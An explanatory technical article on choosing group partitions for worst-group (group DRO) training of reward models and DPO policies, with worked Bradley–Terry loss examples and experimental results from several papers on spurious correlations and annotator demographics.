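# Choosing group partitions for robust reward model training

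## What is a worst-group loss, and where do the groups come in?

A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The number should be higher for answers people would like more. Developers of chat assistants train reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then scores answers in place of those people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a later stage of training that adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Errors in the reward model can therefore carry over into the assistant.

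Ordinary training lowers the reward model's average error over all the human comparisons. That average can be low even when the model does badly on a minority of comparisons, such as those from one set of annotators or about one subject. One remedy is to choose how to divide the comparisons into groups, then train the model to do better on whichever group currently has the highest error.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

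A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two answers and a label that records which one an annotator preferred. The preferred answer is called chosen, $y_w$, and the other rejected, $y_l$. To train on these labels, most work assumes Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the model's usual form for language models, in which each answer has a score $r$ and the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

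$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley–Terry loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of this probability.

An annotator compared two answers to the prompt "How do I remove duplicates from a Python list?" and preferred a two-line answer to a page-long one. If the reward model scores the short answer 2.0 and the long one 1.0, the difference of 1 gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

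### From the average to the worst group

Average-loss training picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the mean of this loss over all $N$ pairs. Machine-learning papers call it empirical risk minimisation. Now suppose a partition, a rule that puts every pair into exactly one of $K$ groups. Group $g$ holds $N_g$ pairs and has mean loss $L_g(\theta)$. The overall average is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta) = \sum_{g=1}^{K} \frac{N_g}{N}\, L_g(\theta),$$

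where $\ell_i$ is the loss on pair $i$. Each group counts in proportion to its size. With 900 pairs in one group and 100 in another, a model with group losses of 0.30 and 1.10 has an average of 0.38. A second model with losses of 0.40 and 0.60 averages 0.42. Average-loss training prefers the first, although its loss on the small group is well above that of a coin flip.

The worst-group loss is the largest of the $L_g$: 1.10 for the first model and 0.60 for the second. Minimax training looks for the parameters that make it as small as possible:

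$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed this objective for large neural networks under the name group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, building on earlier proposals for smaller or different problems. They applied it to image and sentence classification, years before anyone applied it to chat assistants. One task was to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men were only 1,387 of 162,770 training examples. Training on the average loss gave 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

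Group DRO at first did no better there, also reaching 41.1%. The network was large enough to fit every training photograph, so every group's training loss could get close to zero, bringing both the maximum and the average close to zero. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty that kept the network from memorising its data, group DRO reached 86.7% on the worst group, against 37.8% for average-loss training under the same penalty. Its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% against 95.8%. A reward model that can memorise its preference pairs should have the same problem.

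The maximum over groups has an equivalent form that is easier to train with. Give each group a weight $\alpha_g$, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and write

$$\min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g\, L_g(\theta).$$

The two forms have the same value because a weighted average can never exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on the worst group. The second form also shows that the training guards against every dataset one could make by changing the groups' shares while keeping the distribution within each group fixed. These datasets make up the mixture set.

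The problem can be seen as a game between two players. One sets the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss, and the other sets the group weights to raise it. If the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), as when training adjusts only a model's last layer, the game has an equilibrium under standard conditions. At equilibrium, all groups with nonzero weight have the same loss, and no other group has a higher loss. There is no such guarantee when a deep network is trained in full.

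Changing the group weights gradually also makes training steadier. Sagawa and colleagues found that an older algorithm, which switched to the group with the highest average loss at each iteration, was unstable in some settings.

### The algorithm, step by step

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the game to preference pairs. Its algorithm alternates between the two players' updates, one sampled pair at a time. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 pairs has a large group of 800 and a small group of 200. Both group weights start at 0.5, and their step size, $\eta_\alpha$, is 0.1.

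1. **Sample a pair.** The algorithm picks a group with probability $N_g/N$ and then a pair from inside it, which comes to the same thing as drawing from the whole dataset at random. Say the pair belongs to the small group and has a loss $\ell$ of 1.31.
2. **Raise that group's weight.** The weight is multiplied by $\exp(\eta_\alpha \cdot \frac{N}{N_g} \cdot \ell)$. Here $N/N_g$ is 5, so the multiplier is about 1.93 and the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.96.
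3. **Renormalise.** Dividing both weights by their sum gives 0.66 for the small group and 0.34 for the large one.
4. **Update the model.** The parameters take a gradient step on the sampled pair, scaled by $\frac{N}{N_g}\alpha_g$ with the new weight. The scale is about 3.3, where average-loss training would use 1.

If the draw had produced a pair from the large group with a loss of 0.31, that group's weight would have risen from 0.50 to 0.51, and the gradient step would have been scaled by 0.64. Every draw raises its own group's weight a little, since the loss is never negative. Over many draws, the groups with larger accumulated losses end up with larger weights.

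The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for how often the algorithm draws each group. It draws a group of 200 in 1,000 a fifth of the time, and multiplying by 5 cancels that. Averaged over draws, the model's step follows $\sum_g \alpha_g \nabla L_g$, the gradient of the weighted objective, in which group size no longer appears. For a tiny group, though, the factor makes single steps very large. Ramesh and colleagues also analyse a variant that picks groups with equal probability and drops the factor. They present the size-proportional version as more numerically stable than the other strategies they studied.

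Their convergence proof shows that the gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of steps. The proof assumes a bounded, convex loss, so it applies when only a model's last layer is trained and gives no guarantee for tuning a whole network. The main text at one point prints the loss without its minus sign, and code that followed it literally would take weight away from badly fitted groups. The definition of the loss earlier in the paper has the correct sign.

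Minimax training can reduce average performance too much, as Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge. As a compromise, they propose replacing $\alpha_g$ with $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g$, where the $\mu_g$ are weights fixed in advance and $\chi$ runs from 0 to 1. The objective is the pure worst-group loss when $\chi = 1$ and uses only the fixed weights when $\chi = 0$. They leave how to choose $\chi$ to later work.

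### A policy in place of a reward model

What Ramesh and colleagues actually train is a policy, meaning the language model that writes the answers, and there is no separate reward model in their method. They rely on a result of Rafailov and colleagues. RLHF's second stage maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and that problem has an exact solution linking the best policy $\pi$ to the reward:

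$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \ln Z(x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The last term cancels because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore computes the loss directly from the policy's probabilities and trains the policy on it. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. With $\beta = 0.1$, log ratios of +6 for the chosen answer and −4 for the rejected one give a score difference of 1 and a loss of 0.31, as in the Python example.

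The group weights work the same way for an explicit reward model, because the update needs only a loss for each pair. Ramesh and colleagues first write the worst-group loss for a reward model and then substitute the policy into it. But their experiments, on synthetic data and on survey answers from five countries, trained policies, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy.

Their short name for the method, GRPO, far more often means Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A "group" there is a set of answers the model samples for a single question, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments. DeepSeekMath's method scores each answer relative to the mean and spread of its set, without partitioning any training data by annotator or subject. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning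 for LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines the two ideas, applying group DRO to bins of prompts sorted by difficulty on top of DeepSeekMath's method. *TPO* (2026) builds on the preference version, keeping the adversarial group weights and adding protection against shifts in the preference labels and in the prompts within each group.

### One pair, three group labels

Suppose the annotator for the earlier Python question was a woman aged 18 to 34, and the pair is one of 10,000 in the dataset. Three sensible partitions would each put the pair in a different group. The counts are invented for illustration.

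| Partition | Source of the label | This pair's group | Pairs in the group | $N/N_g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who annotated the pair | Annotator's record | Women aged 18–34 | 2,000 | 5 |
| What the prompt concerns | Dataset's origin, or a classifier | Code | 1,250 | 8 |
| Whether length favours the chosen answer | Word counts and the preference label | Chosen answer shorter | 4,000 | 2.5 |

The pair's text and loss are the same in every row, but each row groups it with different pairs. Under the first partition, its weight rises when the model predicts young women's preferences badly, on any subject. Under the second, its weight rises when the model does badly on code, regardless of who annotated the pairs. The third partition concerns a suspected bias. If longer answers usually win in the training data, a model can score well by rewarding length, but it will then fail on pairs like this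 one, where the shorter answer won.

The three labels also become available at different times. A prompt's subject is known whenever the model runs, and a user's demographic group may be. The length label exists only after someone has compared two answers and picked one. Ramesh and colleagues add a description of the group to the prompt so that one model can learn different preferences for different groups. Doing that with the length label would reveal which answer was chosen, because a model given "the chosen answer is shorter" could simply favour the shorter one. With a length partition, training can use the group but the model's input must leave it out, as in the work of Sagawa and colleagues, whose groups also depend on the correct label.

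None of these methods checks whether the partition is good. Sagawa and colleagues assume that the group of every training example is known, and they define the groups using prior knowledge of what might go wrong. Ramesh and colleagues also consider only known groups, and mention clustering and expert advice as ways to find groups when none are recorded.

Group labels are rarely available in practice, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They compared several correction methods for image classifiers, including group DRO, and ran the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels recovered by an automated tool. The tool worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. Even perfect labels are little evidence that the partition is worth training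 on. If someone grouped the preference pairs by the day of the week on which the annotator worked, the algorithm would still run, and it would focus on reducing the loss for whichever day had the highest loss.

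## Which failures can a given partition correct?

Suppose a reward model has learned to favour bulleted lists. In its training data, every pair has one answer with bullets and one without, and the bulleted answer won 80% of the time. If a developer groups the pairs by day of the week, that share will probably be close to 80% in every group. Group DRO can then double Tuesday's weight or ignore Friday, but the bulleted answer still wins about 80% of the reweighted data, so rewarding bullets lowers the loss as much as before.

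Group weights cannot reach beyond the mixture set, which in symbols is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g P_g \;:\; \alpha_g \ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g = 1 \Big\},$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of pairs inside group $g$. Let $a_g$ be the share of bias-aligned pairs in that group, here the pairs in which the chosen answer has the bullets. The share in the reweighted data is $\sum_g \alpha_g a_g$, a weighted average that always lies between the smallest and the largest $a_g$. If the groups have shares of 90% and 60%, the weights can bring the overall share down to 60% and no further. Bullets stop predicting the label at 50%, and the weights can only get there if at least one group has a share of 50% or less.

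A toy reward model that scores answers only by their bullets minimizes its Bradley–Terry loss when it scores the bulleted answer higher by $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the aligned share. This gap is 1.39 when the share is 80%, 0.41 at 60% and zero at 50%. A real reward model also uses the rest of the answer, so its numbers would differ, but a partition whose groups all have the same share does not push it to rely less on bullets.

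### Groups that combine the wrong pairs

Groups can differ greatly and still leave a false correlation in place. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) start from an ideal dataset in which a misleading attribute is unrelated to the label. For a classifier of cows and camels, this dataset would include cows in deserts and camels on grass. They call a partition clean if each group holds a single combination of attribute and label. Some weighting of those groups recreates the ideal data. In an imperfect partition, the groups hold several combinations, and no weighting recreates the ideal data.

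The example has a misleading attribute $A$ (written $S$ in the original), a label $Y$ and two groups of equal size. The table below covers the case where half of each group has $A=0$, and adds the effect of giving group 1 weight $\alpha$.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of $Y=1$ when $A=0$ | 0.5 | 0 | $0.5\alpha$ |
| Chance of $Y=1$ when $A=1$ | 1 | 0.5 | $0.5 + 0.5\alpha$ |
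| Difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The difference in the last row is 0.5 for every $\alpha$, but it would be zero if $A$ did not predict $Y$. Group 2 has the only examples with $A=1$ and $Y=0$, which contradict the false rule. But all of its examples with $A=0$ also have $Y=0$, as the rule predicts. Raising the group's weight therefore weakens the correlation for $A=1$ and strengthens it for $A=0$ by the same amount.

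Zhou and colleagues then trained real models on three tasks, each with a clean and an imperfect partition. The first was the hair-colour task that Sagawa and colleagues used. In the imperfect version, all the blond men share a group with an equal number of dark-haired men, 48,749 dark-haired women and no blond women, so any extra weight on the blond men also falls on those women and teaches the network that women have dark hair. The second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or has no bearing on another, where words such as "no" and "never" often appear in contradictions. The third was to sort tweets into abusive, hateful, spam and normal, where markers of minority dialects are correlated with the toxic labels.

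The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of attribute and label in the test data, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Average-loss training | Group DRO, clean partition | Group DRO, imperfect partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% |

With the imperfect partitions, group DRO did about as well as ignoring the groups. Zhou and colleagues designed two of those partitions to create conflicts, so the hair and sentence results only show that such a failure is possible. But someone might well choose the tweet partition, which groups tweets by the dialect a classifier predicts, without splitting each dialect by label. Drawing equally from the four dialects did worse than ignoring them, at 26.1%. Group DRO did no better with eight clusters found automatically from the tweets' text, reaching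 32.8%.

### Fifteen partitions of the same data

A developer usually chooses groups after noticing that a model does worse on some of them. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested whether that is a good reason to choose those groups. They modelled their experiment on a chest X-ray classifier that did better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex had not removed the gap. Later work found that the classifier was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these appeared in different proportions in images of men and women. When the test data were balanced for those objects, the classifier did equally well for both sexes.

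The experiment has a label $Y$, a misleading attribute $A$ and a bystander attribute $S$, each with two values. $A$ corresponds to the drains and wires, and $S$ to sex.

| Dataset | Label $Y$ | Misleading attribute $A$ | Bystander $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Odd or even | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
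| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | Toxic | Mentions gender | Mentions religion |

In the training data, $A$ and $Y$ agree in 95% of examples with $S=0$ and 80% of those with $S=1$, or 87.5% overall. In the test data, they agree in 50% of examples. On data like the training set, a model that predicted $Y$ from $A$ alone would be more accurate for $S=0$ than for $S=1$, even though it never used $S$.

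Average-loss training picked up the shortcut. Accuracy on the X-rays was 0.898 on held-out data with the same bias and 0.659 on the unbiased test set. In the biased held-out data, which is all a developer would normally have, the accuracy gap between $S$ groups was larger than the gap between $A$ groups in all four datasets. For the X-rays, the gap was 11.6 points between $S$ groups and 5.8 between $A$ groups. A developer who chose the partition with the larger gap would therefore have grouped by $S$.

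Alloula and colleagues tried 15 partitions with group DRO and with resampling, which draws equally from every group. Six partitions used one or more of $Y$, $A$ and $S$. A seventh separated the examples where $A$ and $Y$ agree from those where they disagree, and an eighth was random. Two more split existing groups at random, which changed little, and the last five mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the $(A,Y)$ groups. They also tested, with 12 partitions, two methods that change the model itself. They trained 306 models, using three random seeds for each setting.

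The table gives accuracy on the worse of the two $S$ groups in the unbiased test data and the accuracy gap between the two groups. Both are averaged over the four datasets and two reweighting methods. The divergence column shows how close reweighting can bring the training data to the test data, where lower values mean a closer match.

| Partition | Divergence | Worst $S$-group accuracy | Gap between $S$ groups |
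|---|---|---|---|
| None (average-loss training) | 0.527 | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Random | 0.527 | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| $S$ | 0.527 | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| $(S,Y)$ | 0.527 | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| $A$ | 0.527 | 0.696 | 0.074 |
| $A$ and $Y$ agree or disagree | 0.113 | 0.772 | 0.040 |
| $(A,Y)$ | 0.113 | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| $(Y,S,A)$ | 0 | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Grouping by $S$ was no better than grouping at random, even for narrowing the gap between the $S$ groups. Grouping by $(A,Y)$ does not use $S$, yet it halved that gap and raised the worse group's accuracy by 7.4 points. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a disparity between groups is not enough reason to train on those groups. It is less clear whether grouping by $S$ does harm. Its average is 1.1 points below the baseline, but the standard deviations are more than twice that difference. They also count results separately for each method and dataset, including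 the two methods that change the model. In that count, grouping by $S$ lowered performance in 10 of 16 cases.

Reweighting helped only when the groups depended on both the misleading attribute $A$ and the label $Y$. Grouping by $A$ alone was not enough because $A$ and $Y$ agree 87.5% of the time in both the $A=0$ and $A=1$ groups, so reweighting those groups cannot change the overall agreement rate. A length partition meets the condition by recording whether the longer answer was chosen. The group labels need not be perfect, since the worst $S$ group still reached 0.741 when half of the $(A,Y)$ group labels were wrong.

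### Measuring the distance by hand

The divergences come from a calculation that can be done by hand. The three attributes divide the data into eight cells, each making up 12.5% of the unbiased test set. The training cells fall into four kinds, each containing one cell for each of the two labels.

| Kind of cell | Share of each cell in training | Share after weighting $(A,Y)$ groups equally |
|---|---|---|
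| $S=0$, $A$ and $Y$ agree | 23.75% | 13.57% |
| $S=0$, $A$ and $Y$ disagree | 1.25% | 5% |
| $S=1$, $A$ and $Y$ agree | 20% | 11.43% |
| $S=1$, $A$ and $Y$ disagree | 5% | 20% |

There are four $(A,Y)$ groups, so each gets a quarter of the weight. Each group where $A$ and $Y$ agree starts with 23.75% + 20% = 43.75% of the data and shrinks to 25%. Each group where they disagree grows from 6.25% to 25%. Inside each group, the two cells keep their original proportions.

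The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. From the unbiased distribution to reweighted data with cell shares $q_c$, it is

$$D = \sum_{c=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \ln \frac{1/8}{q_c}.$$

For the original training data, this gives

$$D = \tfrac14\,(\ln 0.526 + \ln 10 + \ln 0.625 + \ln 2.5) = \tfrac14\,(-0.642 + 2.303 - 0.470 + 0.916) \approx 0.527.$$

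The 1.25% cells contribute the most to $D$, because the unbiased data has ten times as many examples of that kind. With equal weights on the $(A,Y)$ groups, the four logarithms are −0.082, 0.916, 0.090 and −0.470, and $D$ falls to 0.113. If each cell is its own group, every share can be exactly 12.5%, which makes $D$ zero.

These results, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), match the published table. However, the paper prints the divergence in the opposite order, from the reweighted data to the unbiased data, which would give the original training data a score of 0.344.

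Grouping by $S$ leaves the divergence at 0.527 because the two $S$ groups already have equal shares. Moving all the weight to $S=1$ would lower the agreement between $A$ and $Y$ from 87.5% to 80%, but it would give no weight to half the kinds of example in the test set.

Alloula and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.113 for $(A,Y)$ to a new correlation between $S$ and $Y$, but the cell shares do not support this, since $S=1$ makes up 62.9% of the reweighted examples for both labels. Instead, $A$ and $Y$ are still correlated within each value of $S$, in opposite directions. They agree in 73% of examples with $S=0$ and in 36% of those with $S=1$. These correlations cancel overall, but a network that picks up both $A$ and $S$ could still exploit them. Adding $S$ to the partition removes the problem, and $(Y,S,A)$ had the best results in the earlier table.

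Across the four datasets, the correlation between divergence and performance on the unbiased test set had an absolute value between 0.73 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because 14 of the 15 partitions for group DRO have a divergence of either 0.527 or between 0.113 and 0.118, so the correlation mostly compares two clusters. Alloula and colleagues also support the pattern theoretically with a bound showing that test error exceeds training error by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the divergence. The bound is too loose to predict results, since it allows 51 extra percentage points of error at a divergence of 0.527 and 24 at 0.113.

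The experiments also differ from reward modeling. All four tasks are classification, and the only bias is a false correlation, although the same pattern appeared on the digits when the overall agreement was weaker, at 77.5%. Alloula and colleagues did not test groups whose labels follow different standards, as annotators' preferences may. They also knew the test distribution exactly, whereas in reward modeling nobody knows how often the bulleted answer should win, and 50% would be the wrong target if bullets make some answers better.

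### A mixture that training can reach but may not choose

If the unbiased distribution is in the mixture set, group DRO comes with a useful guarantee. Let $\alpha^*$ be the weights that produce that distribution. Then

$$L_{\text{unbiased}}(\theta) = \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha^*_g\, L_g(\theta) \le \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

so lowering the worst-group loss also lowers a ceiling on the unbiased loss. If the distribution lies outside the set, the inequality can fail, and every group can have a low loss because the model uses the same false rule in all of them. Reachability is necessary in this sense. Something other than the weights, such as new data, might still remove the bias. Coming close can also be enough in practice, as the $(A,Y)$ results suggest.

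The existence of an unbiased mixture is not sufficient, because the algorithm looks for the mixture with the highest loss, which may be far from the unbiased one. Suppose there are two groups of prompts. In the first, about matters of taste, the bulleted answer wins 60% of the time, and annotators disagree so often that no model can get the loss below 0.60. In the second, about facts, the bulleted answer wins 40% of the time and the labels are consistent. Equal weights would cancel the correlation between bullets and winning. But if a model trained only on the first group has a loss of 0.60 there and 0.40 on the second, moving any weight to the second group would lower the weighted loss. The algorithm therefore keeps all the weight on the first group, and the model trains on data in which bulleted answers win 60% of the time.

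Resampling avoids this problem because it fixes the weights in advance. Equal weights are right for the $(Y,S,A)$ partition because the test set has cells of equal size. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that group DRO may not find the weights with the lowest divergence, since it does not train to minimize divergence and differences in difficulty between groups can lead it to other weights. A developer who knows the right mixture can set those weights directly. Group DRO is more useful when the mixture is unknown, but then it also gives more weight to groups that are merely hard.

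### Allowing change inside the groups

Another remedy for a poor partition is to reweight the examples within each group as well as the groups themselves. Zhou and colleagues' method, group-conditional DRO, does both. It periodically raises the weights of the examples with the highest loss in each group. It raises a smaller fraction of the examples in larger groups, so the extra weight goes to a minority of badly fitted examples.

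With the imperfect partitions, the method reached 82.9% on the worst hair-colour group, 75.3% on the sentence pairs and 48.4% on the tweets, well above group DRO each time. Average accuracy on the tweets fell from 79.7% to 72.0%. The method still needed good group labels, because Zhou and colleagues chose its settings using the worst clean group in the validation data. Another risk with preference data is that the method would give more weight to pairs whose loss is high because they are mislabelled.

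Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, address a different weakness, which is that a small group may not represent the cases it stands for. They let each example move a short distance in the network's internal representation while keeping its label. If $z(x)$ is the output of the last layer before the classifier, the training objective is

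$$\min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[ \max_{\|z'-z(x)\| \le \epsilon_g} \ell(\theta; z', y) \Big], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{N_g}}.$$

Each training step moves an example's representation in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back if it has moved further than the radius $\epsilon_g$. The step then uses the moved example to update the group weights and then the model. Smaller groups get a larger radius because their few examples are less reliable. With $\epsilon = 0$ the objective is ordinary group DRO.

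To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the minority group between training and testing. In the hair-colour task, the blond men in the training set had no glasses and those in the test set all did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%, while the new method reached 72.1%. The gains were smaller in two other image tasks, from 65.9% to 71.8% on digits that were upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in testing, and from 91.7% to 93.7% on birds. In every case the groups were correctly defined by label and misleading attribute. The results therefore show that the method helps when the data change within a good partition, but not whether it helps when the partition itself is bad.

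*TPO* applies this idea to preference pairs and, like Ramesh and colleagues, trains a policy with DPO. It allows for three kinds of change: the groups' shares can move up to a set distance from their training values, the prompts' numerical representations can shift slightly, and up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels can be flipped.

The label part has a simple exact form. Let $m$ be the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers, and $\ell(m) = \ln(1+e^{-m})$ the Bradley–Terry loss. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels flips, the expected loss is

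$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m,$$

because $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$. The worst case is to flip as many labels as allowed when $m$ is positive and none when it is negative, which gives

$$\ell_\rho(m) = \ell(m) + \rho \max(m, 0).$$

The ordinary loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, but this loss is lowest at $m = \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ when $\rho$ is below one half. With $\rho = 0.05$, the loss is lowest at a difference of 2.94, which gives the recorded preference a probability of 95%.

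The full objective puts the parts together. Apart from a constant for each group, it is

$$\min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g \frac{1}{N_g} \sum_{i \in g} \max_{\delta} \Big[ \ell_{\rho_g}\big(m_i(h_i + \delta)\big) - \frac{\gamma_g}{2}\|\delta\|^2 \Big],$$

where $h_i$ is the representation of prompt $i$, $\delta$ is its movement and $\gamma_g$ sets the cost of moving it. Training alternates between moving the prompts, updating the group weights and updating the policy.

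The main experiments used short social-media texts labelled with emotions. A trained emotion model, not people, supplied the preferences, and clustering divided the data into six groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, first when only the groups' shares changed at test time and then when prompts and preferences changed too.

| Training method | Groups' shares changed | All three changed |
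|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.15% | 76.40% |
| Group weights only | 76.76% | 76.11% |
| Label protection only | 77.98% | 76.11% |
| Prompt protection only | 80.43% | 79.65% |
| All three | 81.65% | 79.94% |

Using group weights alone gave nearly the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary DPO, even when only the groups' shares had changed. The difference was at most 1.3 points across all five test conditions, and smaller still for a second model, LLaMA-3.2-1B. Most of the improvement came from moving the prompts. Automatic clusters helped group DRO just as little in Zhou and colleagues' tweet experiment.

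In a separate experiment, *TPO* deliberately flipped some training labels. A method designed for random label noise did best when the flips were random, but the three-part method did best at the higher flip rates when the flips targeted the pairs with the clearest preferences. On general benchmarks, the three-part method mostly scored within about a point of DPO. Its largest gains were in instruction following, where an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 75.4 to 79.6 with $\rho$ at 0.005.

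None of the three changes alters the answers themselves. With the bias towards bullets, for example, if bulleted answers win 80% of the pairs in every group, neither moving the prompts nor reweighting the groups changes that share, and only the label protection has any effect. For the toy model whose only feature is bullets, $\rho = 0.05$ flips the labels of a twentieth of the bias-aligned pairs, which lowers their share from 80% to 76% and the model's extra score for bullets from 1.39 to 1.15.

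## What does grouping by annotator demographics achieve?

Suppose annotators over 65 supply a tenth of the preference pairs, and a reward model predicts their choices badly. The cause may be a lack of data. Older annotators may ask more about pensions, for example, and few of the training pairs may cover that subject. Giving their pairs more weight makes pensions count for more in training. This need not make predictions much worse for younger annotators, because a single score can be right for everyone.

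Another possible cause is that older annotators want different answers to the same prompts. A reward model that takes only the prompt and the answer as input cannot rank answer 1 above answer 2 for one group and below it for another. Reweighting then changes whose preferences the score matches, but no weighting satisfies both groups.

### Two groups and one score

Take one prompt with two answers. Group A supplies 90% of the labels and prefers answer 1 with probability 0.8. Group B supplies the other 10% and prefers it with probability 0.3. A reward model that does not know the annotator's group gives answer 1 a lead of $m = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ and predicts the same probability, $\sigma(m)$, for both groups. If a share $q$ of a group's labels favour answer 1, the other $1-q$ act like the flipped labels in *TPO*, and the group's mean loss is

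$$L_q(m) = \ln(1+e^{-m}) + (1-q)\,m.$$

Average-loss training matches the overall share, which is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. The lead is then $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

For the minimax solution, subtract one group's loss from the other's:

$$L_{0.8}(m) - L_{0.3}(m) = (0.3 - 0.8)\,m = -0.5\,m.$$

Group B has the higher loss when the lead $m$ is positive, and group A when it is negative. B's loss falls as $m$ decreases to −0.85, where it is lowest, and A's falls as $m$ increases to 1.39, so moving $m$ towards 0 from either side reduces the higher loss. The worst-group loss is therefore lowest at $m = 0$, where the model gives the two answers equal scores and predicts 0.5.

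Any two groups whose shares lie on opposite sides of one half, as 0.8 and 0.3 do, produce a tie, whatever the groups' sizes. When both shares lie on the same side, minimax training fits the group whose share is closer to one half. For example, if the shares were 0.8 and 0.6, both groups would favour answer 1, and the group at 0.6 would have the higher loss at every positive $m$. Training would then minimise that group's loss alone and predict 0.6.

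The group weights lead to the same result. With weight $\alpha$ on group A, the share of labels favouring answer 1 is $0.8\alpha + 0.3(1-\alpha)$. The lowest loss a model can reach is greatest when this share is 0.5, so the player who sets the weights brings the share as close to 0.5 as possible. Here that means $\alpha = 0.4$, which raises group B's weight from 10% to 60%.

| Reward model | Predicted probability of answer 1 | Loss for group A | Loss for group B |
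|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.75 | 0.507 | 1.057 |
| Minimax training | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Group given as input | 0.80 for A, 0.30 for B | 0.500 | 0.611 |

The last row shows each group's loss floor, which is above zero because the group's own members disagree.

A real dataset has many prompts but only one weight per group, so the scores rarely tie exactly. Suppose half the prompts look like this one, and in the other half the groups swap preferences. By symmetry, the minimax weights are equal, so the model predicts 0.55 on both kinds of prompt. Average-loss training would predict 0.75 and 0.35.

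A tie in reward between two answers has a large effect on the assistant. Under the policy formula of Rafailov and colleagues, a lead of $m$ multiplies the odds of answer 1 by $e^{m/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of $\ln 3$ multiplies them by $3^{10}$, about 59,000, so a 75% majority among the labels makes the assistant almost certain to give answer 1. A tie, where $m = 0$, leaves the odds where they were before training. Minimax training therefore keeps the majority's view from dominating, but it does not teach the assistant to give either group its preferred answer.

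### Telling the model who is asking

If the reward model receives the group along with the prompt, it can give answer 1 a lead of 1.39 for group A and −0.85 for group B, so the two groups' preferences no longer conflict. Group weights then matter only when the groups compete for something else, such as the capacity of a small model.

Ramesh and colleagues mostly tested this situation. In their synthetic tests, they trained a policy on 300 preference pairs from two groups to choose among eight actions. Weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size did nearly as well as the adversarial weights when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, this weighting had no effect, while the adversarial weights lowered the worst-group loss.

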